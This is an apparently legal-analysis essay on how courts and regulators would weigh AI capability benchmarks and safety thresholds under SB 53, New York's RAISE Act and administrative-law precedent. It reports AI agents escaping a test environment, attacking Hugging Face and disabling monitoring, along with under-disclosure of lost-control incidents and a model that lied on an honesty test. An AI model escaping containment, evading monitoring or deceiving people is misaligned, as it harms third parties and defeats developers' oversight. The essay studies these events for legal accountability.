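New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law at its enactment, also gives a ceiling of $3 million for later violations and notes that private parties cannot sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that, unlike SB 53, the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power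 to make rules. If that power extends to how companies assess their thresholds, the department could demand evidence of validity that neither statute requires.

### Broken rules, misdescribed results and weak tests

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep a model off the internet during testing if the model solves at least 50 of the framework's 100 cyber tasks. The developer then announces that a new model solved 41. A plaintiff could challenge this finding in three ways, which need very different evidence.

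The developer may have broken its own rule, for example by connecting the model to the internet after it later scored 55, a score at which the framework barred internet access. To prove this, the plaintiff needs the framework, the score and the access logs. The plaintiff does not need to show that the tasks measure real hacking ability, because the developer tied its promise to the score.

The developer may have misdescribed its results. If engineers ran the test five times, got 41, 52, 54, 55 and 57, and published only the 41, the announcement was misleading even if the test was worthless. Internal records would prove most of this. An expert might explain to the court what a run is, but would not have to defend or attack the benchmark.

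Or the test may have been too weak to support the finding. The developer could have honestly reported the 41 from a single run in which the model had no tools and one attempt at each task. The plaintiff would argue that this result gave the developer no basis for treating the model as safe to connect. Only this claim challenges the test's validity. The plaintiff normally has the burden of proof and so needs an expert, who might show that the same model solves 70 tasks with ordinary hacking tools. The developer would then need its own expert to defend the test.

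In federal court, both experts would face the Daubert criteria. California's state courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which the state's Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinion that is speculative or relies on material that cannot reasonably support it. California judges also still ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted.

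SB 53 does not make weak testing a violation in itself, but a weak test could contribute to one. If a developer's framework promises sound testing, a poor test breaks the developer's own rule. Alternatively, the Attorney General might show that a published assurance was misleading, and the developer might respond that the assurance was reasonable under the circumstances. SB 53 does not specify who must prove this, but a party relying on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. If courts follow that rule, the developer would have to explain why it was reasonable to trust the test, which is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a validity argument.

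### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that the High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

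OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought it was clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project framed this as a claim about a broken rule, which a court could decide by reading the framework. OpenAI's defence makes the validity of its own finding matter, because if the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, OpenAI's compliance depends on its finding that the model lacked it. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, states that the company lacked robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had used proxy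 tests such as TerminalBench and its own experts' judgement.

Both sides could cite the same document. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI's own practice-network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and executing attacks in several stages. An expert supporting the Midas Project's position would have to show that the proxies could miss the ability in question, while an expert for OpenAI would have to show how the proxies relate to that ability.

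The High rating itself has a more careful basis. OpenAI used three kinds of cyber test and listed each one's weaknesses. For example, its practice networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network. The company considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It applied the rating because it could not rule out that capability, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had it.

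The scoring rule for the practice networks shows how an accurate figure could still mislead. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, but a pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. If attempts were independent and a model had a 10% chance of success on each, its chance of passing a scenario would be

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

so a model that failed nine times in ten could be expected to get about the same result. OpenAI disclosed the rule. A developer that published only the 80%, and let readers take it for the share of attacks that succeed, would invite a claim that it had misdescribed its results.

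### The suits of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports about 700 agents.

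The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes. A breach of SB 53 could therefore still become part of the case.

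The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies and misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. According to the state, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The disputed evidence therefore concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it reported, not whether a benchmark measures hacking ability.

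According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

Capability scores could still help the state, because it alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. To prove that knowledge, the state can show that OpenAI's staff saw high scores and took them seriously, without proving that the scores were valid. But if the state offers a score to prove what a model could actually do, the score has to be a sound measure of that ability.

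The state is seeking court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, as well as $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $400,000 in total. They would be far larger if it counted each misled customer separately. The court orders may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, also under California's laws on unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The developers could dismiss these warnings,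 which are not test results, as general remarks about the future. The nonprofits would then probably need evidence about particular models, much of it from the developers' own evaluations. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property, which the Attorney General does not have to do.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and outside evidence

The Hugging Face attack also started an argument about whether OpenAI's models had already crossed the company's highest threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy was to halt development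 of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

Several safety experts thought the attack met this definition. The head of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were serious enough. Because the evidence was a real attack, the usual doubt about whether test tasks resemble the real world did not apply, and the remaining doubt was about what the threshold meant.

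In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a forthcoming model, Astra, to be at the critical level and had paused some internal work on it until the company could strengthen security. Whether pausing some work amounts to halting development is another compliance question, which can't be settled with a benchmark.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published outside evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). In every completed run, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models.

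A court would have reason to give weight to this, because the institute is independent of OpenAI and did not run the test for a lawsuit. But the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so an opponent could question whether they would have succeeded against a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also relevant to the summer's argument, because it was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. They suggest that it may have fallen short of Critical on its own, but they do not show what it could do alongside the more capable unreleased model that took part.

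Here the institute confirmed a finding that added to the company's duties. A similar result would help a plaintiff more if the company had placed its model below the threshold. Without one, the plaintiff would need access to the model, or at least to its test records, to show that the company's evaluation was too weak.

### Workado and the duty to have evidence first

Advertising law offers a more direct way to challenge a weak test, because it requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from guessing when half the texts are AI-written.

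According to the FTC, Workado promoted the tool for general use, although the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. A high score on academic texts could have been genuine without supporting a claim about blog posts. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a model on isolated puzzles and then claimed that the model could not break into company networks.

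Workado settled, and the FTC finalized the order in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. For technical claims, the FTC usually takes this to mean tests or studies that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. If a company claims a particular level of proof in an advertisement, such as "tests show", it must have at least that much. Otherwise, the FTC weighs factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable.

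Under this standard, a developer that announced "our evaluations show that the model is below Critical" would need to have had evaluations supporting that conclusion when it made the announcement. Tests run only after a complaint would not meet it. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex would need much less support.

The Workado case was a settlement, so it does not bind any court, and a safety report for a new model may not count as advertising. The standard also applies only to companies that make a claim, and it is mostly officials rather than private plaintiffs who can use it. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a California appeals court required a private plaintiff to prove that a homeopathic remedy seller's claims were false, rather than requiring the seller to prove them true. The court noted that state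 law lets the Attorney General and certain other officials demand the evidence behind an advertising claim.

### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that tests its models thoroughly creates records that a plaintiff can use against it. Boone reports that California's Attorney General cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to run such studies, or at least not to publish them.

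There is some evidence that companies already respond to binding thresholds by weakening them. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic complied with SB 53 by publishing a separate document, which is much thinner than its voluntary safety policy and lacks binding safeguards at each risk level. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the voluntary policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under the policy's old version to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has accused several of these companies of breaking their commitments, but Karnofsky's account comes from inside Anthropic.

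Precise thresholds have not always worked better. In August 2025 xAI stated that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the threshold did not apply to models meant for coding. The apparent breach was easy to see because the threshold was numerical, so the public has good reason to want numerical thresholds, though company lawyers have the same reason to avoid them.

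The effect of liability on developers depends on which claims plaintiffs can bring. If developers are liable only for breaking their own rules, their safest policy is a vague one. If they are liable only for misdescribing results, they can protect themselves by publishing less, although SB 53 sets a minimum by requiring summaries of whatever assessments they make. Liability for inadequately supported findings gives developers a reason to test, because a developer that skips the tests has no evidence to defend its claim that a model is safe to release, and its failure to test could itself be the fault in a negligence suit.

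This reply is convincing about testing but less so about vagueness. A developer that never states a clear finding gives a plaintiff little to challenge, and SB 53 requires thresholds without specifying how precise they must be. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that this flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher would instead have an expert body outside the companies write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to do something similar sooner by using its rulemaking power to specify what a threshold must contain.

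## What State Farm review asks of an agency that relies on a score

When an agency rather than a developer sets a threshold, the agency has to defend it. The main law for federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under it, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". New York courts apply a similar test to state agencies, so the state's Department of Financial Services could face that test if it defined thresholds for developers.

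In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation tied to the evidence. The judge does not rerun the benchmark or decide whether another would have been a wiser choice. Some federal decisions are exempt from this review, but suppose Model A's designation is not.

Separate legal writing is about whether agencies may use AI to draft rules or sort public comments. It mainly covers whether officials did their own reasoning, whereas here the AI model is the product the agency regulates. The two subjects overlap if the agency uses a language model to mark Model A's answers, because the agency would then have to explain why it trusts that model's marking.

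### The seatbelt case

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department turned to "passive restraints", such as airbags and automatic seatbelts, which work without any effort from the occupant. In 1977 it ordered manufacturers to start fitting one or the other in the 1982 model year. It expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts permanently.

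The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled the requirement. It said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, so the requirement did not justify its cost of about $1 billion. State Farm, an insurance company, sued.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags, which it still considered effective. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious response was to stop accepting them, but NHTSA had not written one sentence about an airbags-only rule. Lawyers for the car industry offered reasons in court, but the justices would not consider reasons the agency had not given.

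The justices split 5–4 on whether NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. This part of the case is closer to a dispute about a benchmark. In surveys of drivers whose cars already had automatic belts, belt use was more than double the usual rate. NHTSA declined to generalise from these surveys because the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The majority left that judgement to the agency, saying courts should hesitate to intrude on this kind of issue.

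The State Farm majority thought NHTSA had overlooked how people use ordinary and automatic seat belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, so inertia might turn many of them into regular users of automatic belts. NHTSA could reject this argument but had to address it. The agency could also act without conclusive data, but citing "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. It had to explain the evidence it had and, in general, why it was acting before looking for more.

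The Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and listed four ways in which an agency normally fails to provide one:

- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its conclusion is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it.

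NHTSA's silence about airbags is the clearest example of the second failure. The four justices who dissented on detachable belts thought the agency's explanation was adequate. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, agrees with them and argues that courts should overturn only decisions that are irrational, unexplained or malicious. He is a law professor who once litigated against federal regulators, so his support for deference here doesn't come simply from sympathy for agencies.

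### Late reasons and undisclosed data

A reviewing court normally considers only the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. It also judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. This second rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had based an order on a mistaken reading of the law on fiduciary duties, and the Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the commission had not used. The commission then reissued the order under its own administrative powers, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

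If Model A's agency first compared its tasks with real intrusions after the developer had sued, it could not use the comparison to defend the original designation, but it could use it to support a new one. *Chenery* therefore gives officials a reason to write down their validity argument before they decide, although an agency that doesn't may be able to make the decision again.

For general rules, courts have also required agencies to show the public their data. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. It relied on tests at two plants, but manufacturers did not see the details until four months after it adopted the rule. An engineer then calculated that the result of one test should have been about 0.404 pounds, not 0.202. EPA did not answer him, even after a court sent the case back for the agency to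 consider his analysis.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, sent the rule back again. The judges said they were not competent to decide whether the engineer was right, but they could see that he had raised a serious problem and wanted EPA to respond to it. They also held that an agency should generally disclose the basis for a rule when proposing it.

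Several of the manufacturers' other objections would apply almost unchanged to a benchmark. EPA had relied heavily on one successful test, at a plant reportedly among the 12 best controlled in the country, without estimating the possible error. No sample lasted more than 30 minutes, but plants would have to meet the standard on a two-hour average. EPA's contractor suggested in a note that the plant had been holding back production, whereas compliance tests had to take place at full production.

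EPA had also limited the smoke's opacity to 10%, which trained observers would judge by eye. In a government trial, all six inspectors saw some opacity in a plume that had none, and three put it above 20%. The court required EPA to show that observers could measure 10% opacity with reasonable accuracy, though it did not treat this trial as decisive. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent would be evidence that the test can distinguish a model just above the threshold from one just below it.

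The D.C. Circuit said that a comment pointing out an error must show why the error could have affected the result. It also said that a party normally cannot raise an objection in court if it never raised it with the agency. A developer that did not give the agency its criticism of the benchmark would probably be unable to use that criticism in court.

The disclosure rule is also less secure than *State Farm*. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the rule had no basis in the text of the APA. His colleagues applied it and required the FCC to release the parts of studies it had blacked out. The rule concerns general regulations, and an agency deciding about a single product usually has fewer procedural duties.

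If an agency published its method but kept the live tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, a developer could challenge most of the method but could not show that a particular live task was faulty. No court has decided whether this much disclosure would be enough.

### What courts leave to the agency

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a number that looks far harder to defend than NHTSA's prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. It put a zero in a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, although it accepted that water might one day get into the burial site.

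The Court gave three reasons for accepting the zero. The commission was using it for a limited purpose that did not include choosing a burial site. Other figures in the table were deliberately pessimistic and offset any optimism in the zero. And the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where courts must generally be at their most deferential. The commission had also openly discussed the uncertainties and explained why they should not affect the licensing of any one plant.

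This level of deference covers scientific predictions, which the Court contrasted with "simple findings of fact". Whether a model could break into a hospital's network is such a prediction, but the number of attempts the testers allowed is a simple fact, and an agency that got it wrong could not expect the same deference. Adler (2021) writes in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that judicial deference is arguably at its peak on scientific and highly technical matters, though he adds in his subtitle that "super-deference" is sometimes "not so super".

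*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) helps an agency that has little data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had loosened its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasting stations in one area. Critics said the FCC had no sound evidence about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC admitted gaps in its data, but it had asked the public for better evidence and received little. It predicted from the data it had that the change would probably not harm ownership by these groups. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision as "reasonable and reasonably explained", and noted that the APA does not generally require agencies to carry out their own studies.

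Courts also give agencies leeway in drawing numerical lines. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the FCC had relaxed price controls on telephone companies in areas where competitors had installed equipment in a set share of the companies' offices. The FCC used that share as a proxy for competition, much as a benchmark score is a proxy for danger. The D.C. Circuit accepted the proxy and said it would not usually overturn such a line unless it was patently unreasonable and had no relationship to the underlying problem.

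This latitude has limits. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same court threw out a rule that no cable company could serve more than 30% of subscribers, because the FCC had not properly accounted for the growth of competition from satellite television. An agency regulating AI could lose for a similar reason if it kept a threshold after most new models had passed it, or after defenders had acquired equally capable tools.

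*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) contains the strongest recent language in favour of agencies. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway in Utah after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found too little in the report about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, by SCOTUSblog's count, and told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about the depth and detail of such a report if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

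A government lawyer would quote that passage in a case about Model A, but the passage concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects without requiring any particular decision. Bolinder thinks the result would have been different under a statute that imposed substantive duties and gave the agency less freedom. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) similarly suggests that the ordinary standard should still apply where gaps in a report mean the agency failed to consider all relevant factors.

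Agencies usually win *State Farm* challenges at the Supreme Court. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whose 2016 survey Bolinder cites, counted 64 that the Court had decided since that case. The agency lost 13% of them, or 8% after leaving out cases that it also lost on statutory grounds. Lower courts may be less predictable. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found in 2007 that Democratic appointees were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, while Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern.

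### EPA's unanswered comment

An agency with a long technical record can still lose in court over one gap in it. In 2022 EPA proposed a single plan to reduce ozone pollution drifting across the borders of 23 states. It set the required pollution controls at the point where further spending in those states would bring very little extra improvement downwind. Commenters warned that some states might drop out, which could change the best level of spending. Courts later blocked EPA from applying the plan to 12 states. EPA kept the same requirements for the rest, noting that it had written the plan to continue if some states left.

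In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement of the plan against the challengers. The majority thought EPA had explained that the plan would continue but not why its requirements would still be cost-effective. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the method did not depend on the number of states, and that the majority had relied on a theory the parties had barely briefed. The decision was only a temporary order, based on who was likely to win.

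The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* argues that the Court put its own technical judgement above that of EPA's scientists on the strength of one oblique remark in a comment. Bolinder sees no change in the standard, because the majority found EPA's explanation missing rather than unpersuasive. His reading fits better with *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County*, where the agencies had discussed the disputed uncertainties at length. But the dissent in *Ohio* shows that the outcome depends heavily on which issues a judge considers important. The practical danger for an AI agency that receives thousands of comments about a benchmark is overlooking an important one.

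### What Loper Bright changed

*State Farm* applies to choices that Congress left to the agency. Courts interpret the statute to decide whether Congress left a particular choice to the agency. For 40 years, under *Chevron*, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

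Suppose Congress had told Model A's agency to designate models "capable of materially assisting a serious cyberattack". The developer could bring two challenges. First, it could argue that the statute doesn't allow the agency to use a benchmark as a proxy for that danger, perhaps because "capable" refers to what a model can do in real conditions and the agency has substituted success at puzzles. The judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency. If the judge allowed the benchmark, the developer could then argue that the agency had used it unreasonably, and the judge would apply the deferential *State Farm* test.

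The first challenge depends heavily on how the statute is drafted. If Congress had written "capable, as the agency determines by testing", the agency would choose the test and a court would enforce only the outer limits of that choice. Bolinder gives the example of an invented statute that lets an agency require a "reasonable number" of filters on a chimney. A rule requiring a million filters would fail as a matter of law, whether or not the agency had explained it. Likewise, a threshold of one task in 100 might catch so many harmless models that no reading of "serious cyberattack" could support it.

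The government will try to frame as much as possible as part of the second question. When *Loper Bright* returned to the appeals court, the government's lawyers accepted that judges decide what "necessary" and "appropriate" mean, but argued that which measures are necessary and appropriate is a factual matter for the agency. Bolinder objects that this would revive *Chevron* under another name. In July 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled for the government in a companion case, partly because it thought those words gave the agency broad discretion.

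The government's argument would be stronger for a benchmark than it was for the fishing boats, where the question was whether the agency had the power to charge companies for observers. Once a court has decided what kind of hacking ability counts, whether a score of 50 is good evidence of it is mostly a question of fact. *Seven County* divided the work in much the same way, with the Court deciding what a "detailed" report meant and the agency largely deciding which details a particular report needed. *Seven County v. Eagle County*, by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on agencies, also stresses this division.

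### Model A's designation, premise by premise

In this example, the agency's statute allows it to use a benchmark, and the agency set the threshold of 50 after inviting public comment. Designation obliges a developer to give officials a month's access before release. Model A's score of 53 justifies that obligation only if several premises hold.

**The model reached the threshold.** The developer would object that the agency ran the test only once, and that another run might have produced 48. The agency's best answer is that its rule refers to a single run under published conditions, which treats every developer alike and prevents endless retesting. A court would probably accept this if the rule says so. If the rule instead covers models "able to solve" half the tasks, one run is weaker evidence, and the agency should explain why it did not repeat the test. Its decision would be very hard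 to defend if officials had ignored five properly conducted runs from the developer that averaged 47.

A mismatch in the set-up is more dangerous for the agency. Suppose it chose the threshold of 50 by studying models that had one attempt at each task, then allowed Model A ten attempts. *Portland Cement* suggests that the agency must explain such a difference. It could sensibly justify ten attempts by replying that criminals also get more than one, but it would still need to explain why a threshold chosen for one attempt should apply. Without further evidence, the designation would probably fail.

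**The model had not seen the answers.** A developer that alleges leaked answers has to show that the leak could have mattered. Suppose k of the 53 tasks that Model A solved had leaked. If the agency disregards those successes but keeps the threshold at 50, four leaked tasks would change the outcome, because 53 − 4 = 49. If it removes the tasks from the test and requires success on half of the rest, the outcome changes only when

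(53 − k) / (100 − k) < 1/2

which means that k must be at least 7. A complaint about two leaked tasks would be immaterial under either method, while a complaint about seven would be material under both.

The agency could answer that it had searched for published solutions and that Model A did equally well on new tasks. It could also say that the developer had refused to let officials search its training data. Either answer would probably be enough. If the agency ignored a specific and material complaint, it would probably lose, as EPA did in *Ohio*. If the agency's files showed that Model A had solved only 5 of 40 new tasks, its explanation would run counter to the evidence, and deference to its scientific expertise would not help it much.

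The assumption that the tasks resemble real attacks is the weakest part of the validity argument, but it may be one of the easier parts to defend in court. The developer would object that nobody had compared the tasks with real intrusions. The agency could reply that it cannot responsibly let a model attack working hospitals, that security specialists built the tasks from flaws in real software, and that some prediction is unavoidable. *State Farm* left the agency to judge how far field studies generalise, and *Baltimore Gas* supports deference to such predictions.

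The difficulty is that the agency could do a better study by comparing benchmark scores with results on a defended practice network. Bolinder reads *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) to mean that an agency may be acting arbitrarily if it fails to obtain or analyse readily available data, but that courts cannot demand data nobody can get. After *Prometheus*, a court is unlikely to order the agency to carry out the study. It could still ask why officials did not wait for one, and they could reply that models are improving too fast, which would be a good answer if the record supported it.

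The agency would also have to address any well-known difference between the test and real conditions. If the test network had no defenders and commenters pointed this out, ignoring the difference would resemble NHTSA's failure to consider inertia. The agency could answer that many small hospitals have nobody watching their networks at night. The court would not require it to prove that defenders make no difference.

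**The ability is dangerous enough to justify the duty.** The developer might say that criminals can do the same things with existing tools, or that a month's delay costs too much. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a decision to regulate power plants because EPA had treated cost as irrelevant, so an agency should consider cost unless its statute indicates otherwise. After considering cost, the agency could argue that a month of access is a modest precaution, and a court would probably leave that balance to the agency. The argument would be weaker if designation blocked the release altogether, because the Court deferred in *Baltimore Gas* partly because the number at issue had a limited purpose.

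An agency could defend 50 as a sensible threshold if the record contained some reason for a number in that region. For example, models scoring above 50 might have been the first to complete an attack without human help. A developer could not then succeed by asking why the agency did not choose 45 or 55. Without any such reason, 50 would look like an arbitrary round number, and the agency would be relying entirely on the court's deference.

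Two of the *State Farm* grounds, reliance on a forbidden factor and an implausible result, would matter less often. The first might apply if emails showed that officials had chosen 50 to catch Model A and spare a favoured competitor. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason did not match its real one. Bolinder considers that case an aberration, and it would be hard to repeat without unusually revealing documents. The second might apply if the agency designated a hobbyist's small model and cleared a system that had broken into hardened networks unaided. Even then, the agency could call the result an isolated anomaly in a test that generally works.

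A court would therefore be most likely to set aside the designation if the agency failed to answer a material complaint about leaked answers, changed the test conditions without explanation, or reached a conclusion that its own results contradict. The court would probably let the agency decide how well the tasks represent real attacks, how much risk to accept and whether to set the line at 50 or 55, provided that the agency had addressed the main objections in writing. A court applying *State Farm* can thus force an agency to state and defend a validity argument, but the agency can win with an argument that a testing specialist would consider weak.

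If the agency lost, it could often give better reasons and make the same decision again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after *Chenery*. But in NHTSA's case, according to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation reconsidered and required passive restraints, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986.

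## Court decisions on contested tests of chemicals and vehicles

Older disputes about laboratory procedures and test tracks help check the prediction that a court would let Model A's agency judge how well its tasks represent real attacks. Several times between 1972 and 2000, companies or campaigners argued in a federal appeals court about whether a regulator's test measured what the rule was about. Whether the agency knew about the test's error and had an answer to it mattered more than the size of the error, which rarely decided the case. In the vehicle cases, the wording of the statute also mattered a lot.

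### An acid test for landfill waste

In US law, waste can count as hazardous because of the harm it might do if disposed of badly. EPA cannot track all waste, so it uses a laboratory test, the Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure, to simulate one case of bad disposal. In that case, water seeps through a landfill holding 5% industrial and 95% municipal waste, then carries contaminants to a drinking well 500 feet away. Chemists grind up a sample of the waste, mix it with an acidic fluid, filter off the liquid and measure the contaminants in it. EPA assumes that water dilutes the contaminants 100-fold on the way to the well, so a waste is hazardous if the liquid contains a listed substance at 100 times the drinking-water limit or more, which for arsenic means 5 milligrams per litre.

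Mining companies and electric utilities challenged the test in *Edison Electric Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 1993). They said their waste did not go to municipal landfills. At least four kinds of mineral waste averaged more than 8,000 tons a year per plant, while two-thirds of municipal landfills took less than that from all sources. Many plants were in dry, remote parts of the West and had their own dumps. EPA had acknowledged that mineral waste was unlikely to lie among the decaying rubbish that produces acid.

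The court held that the statute allowed EPA to use one test for every waste, even though Congress had told the agency to make sure the test "accurately predicts" leaching. It reasoned that EPA could not know in advance where each waste would end up, so it was reasonable to assume a single pessimistic scenario. This part of the ruling relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled.

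But the court also held, citing *State Farm*, that the test had to bear "some rational relationship" to the wastes EPA applied it to. EPA needed some factual support for thinking that mineral waste could plausibly go to municipal landfills, or that it met similar acid conditions elsewhere, but it had none. It did not have to show that the waste usually went to such landfills. The court sent the issue back to EPA for a better explanation but left the rule in place.

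In the same case, paper manufacturers complained that EPA's calculation left out the natural breakdown of chloroform underground. EPA had deliberately set the breakdown rate to zero. It explained that the rate varies with temperature and acidity across the country, and that the manufacturers' data did not cover this variation. The court accepted the explanation, so an agency can keep a known inaccuracy if it has a good reason for not correcting it yet.

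EPA had no such reason in the D.C. Circuit's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998). Aluminium smelters use steel pots lined with carbon. Used linings contain cyanide, arsenic and fluoride, and EPA banned burying them unless treatment brought them within set limits. It used the leaching test to measure arsenic and fluoride. Reynolds Metals did almost all the treatment in the country. It crushed the linings, mixed them with limestone and an alkaline mud called brown sand, heated the mixture in a kiln and buried the residue in a landfill used only for that residue.

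The treated waste passed the test. EPA then learned what was in the liquid that actually collected in the landfill:

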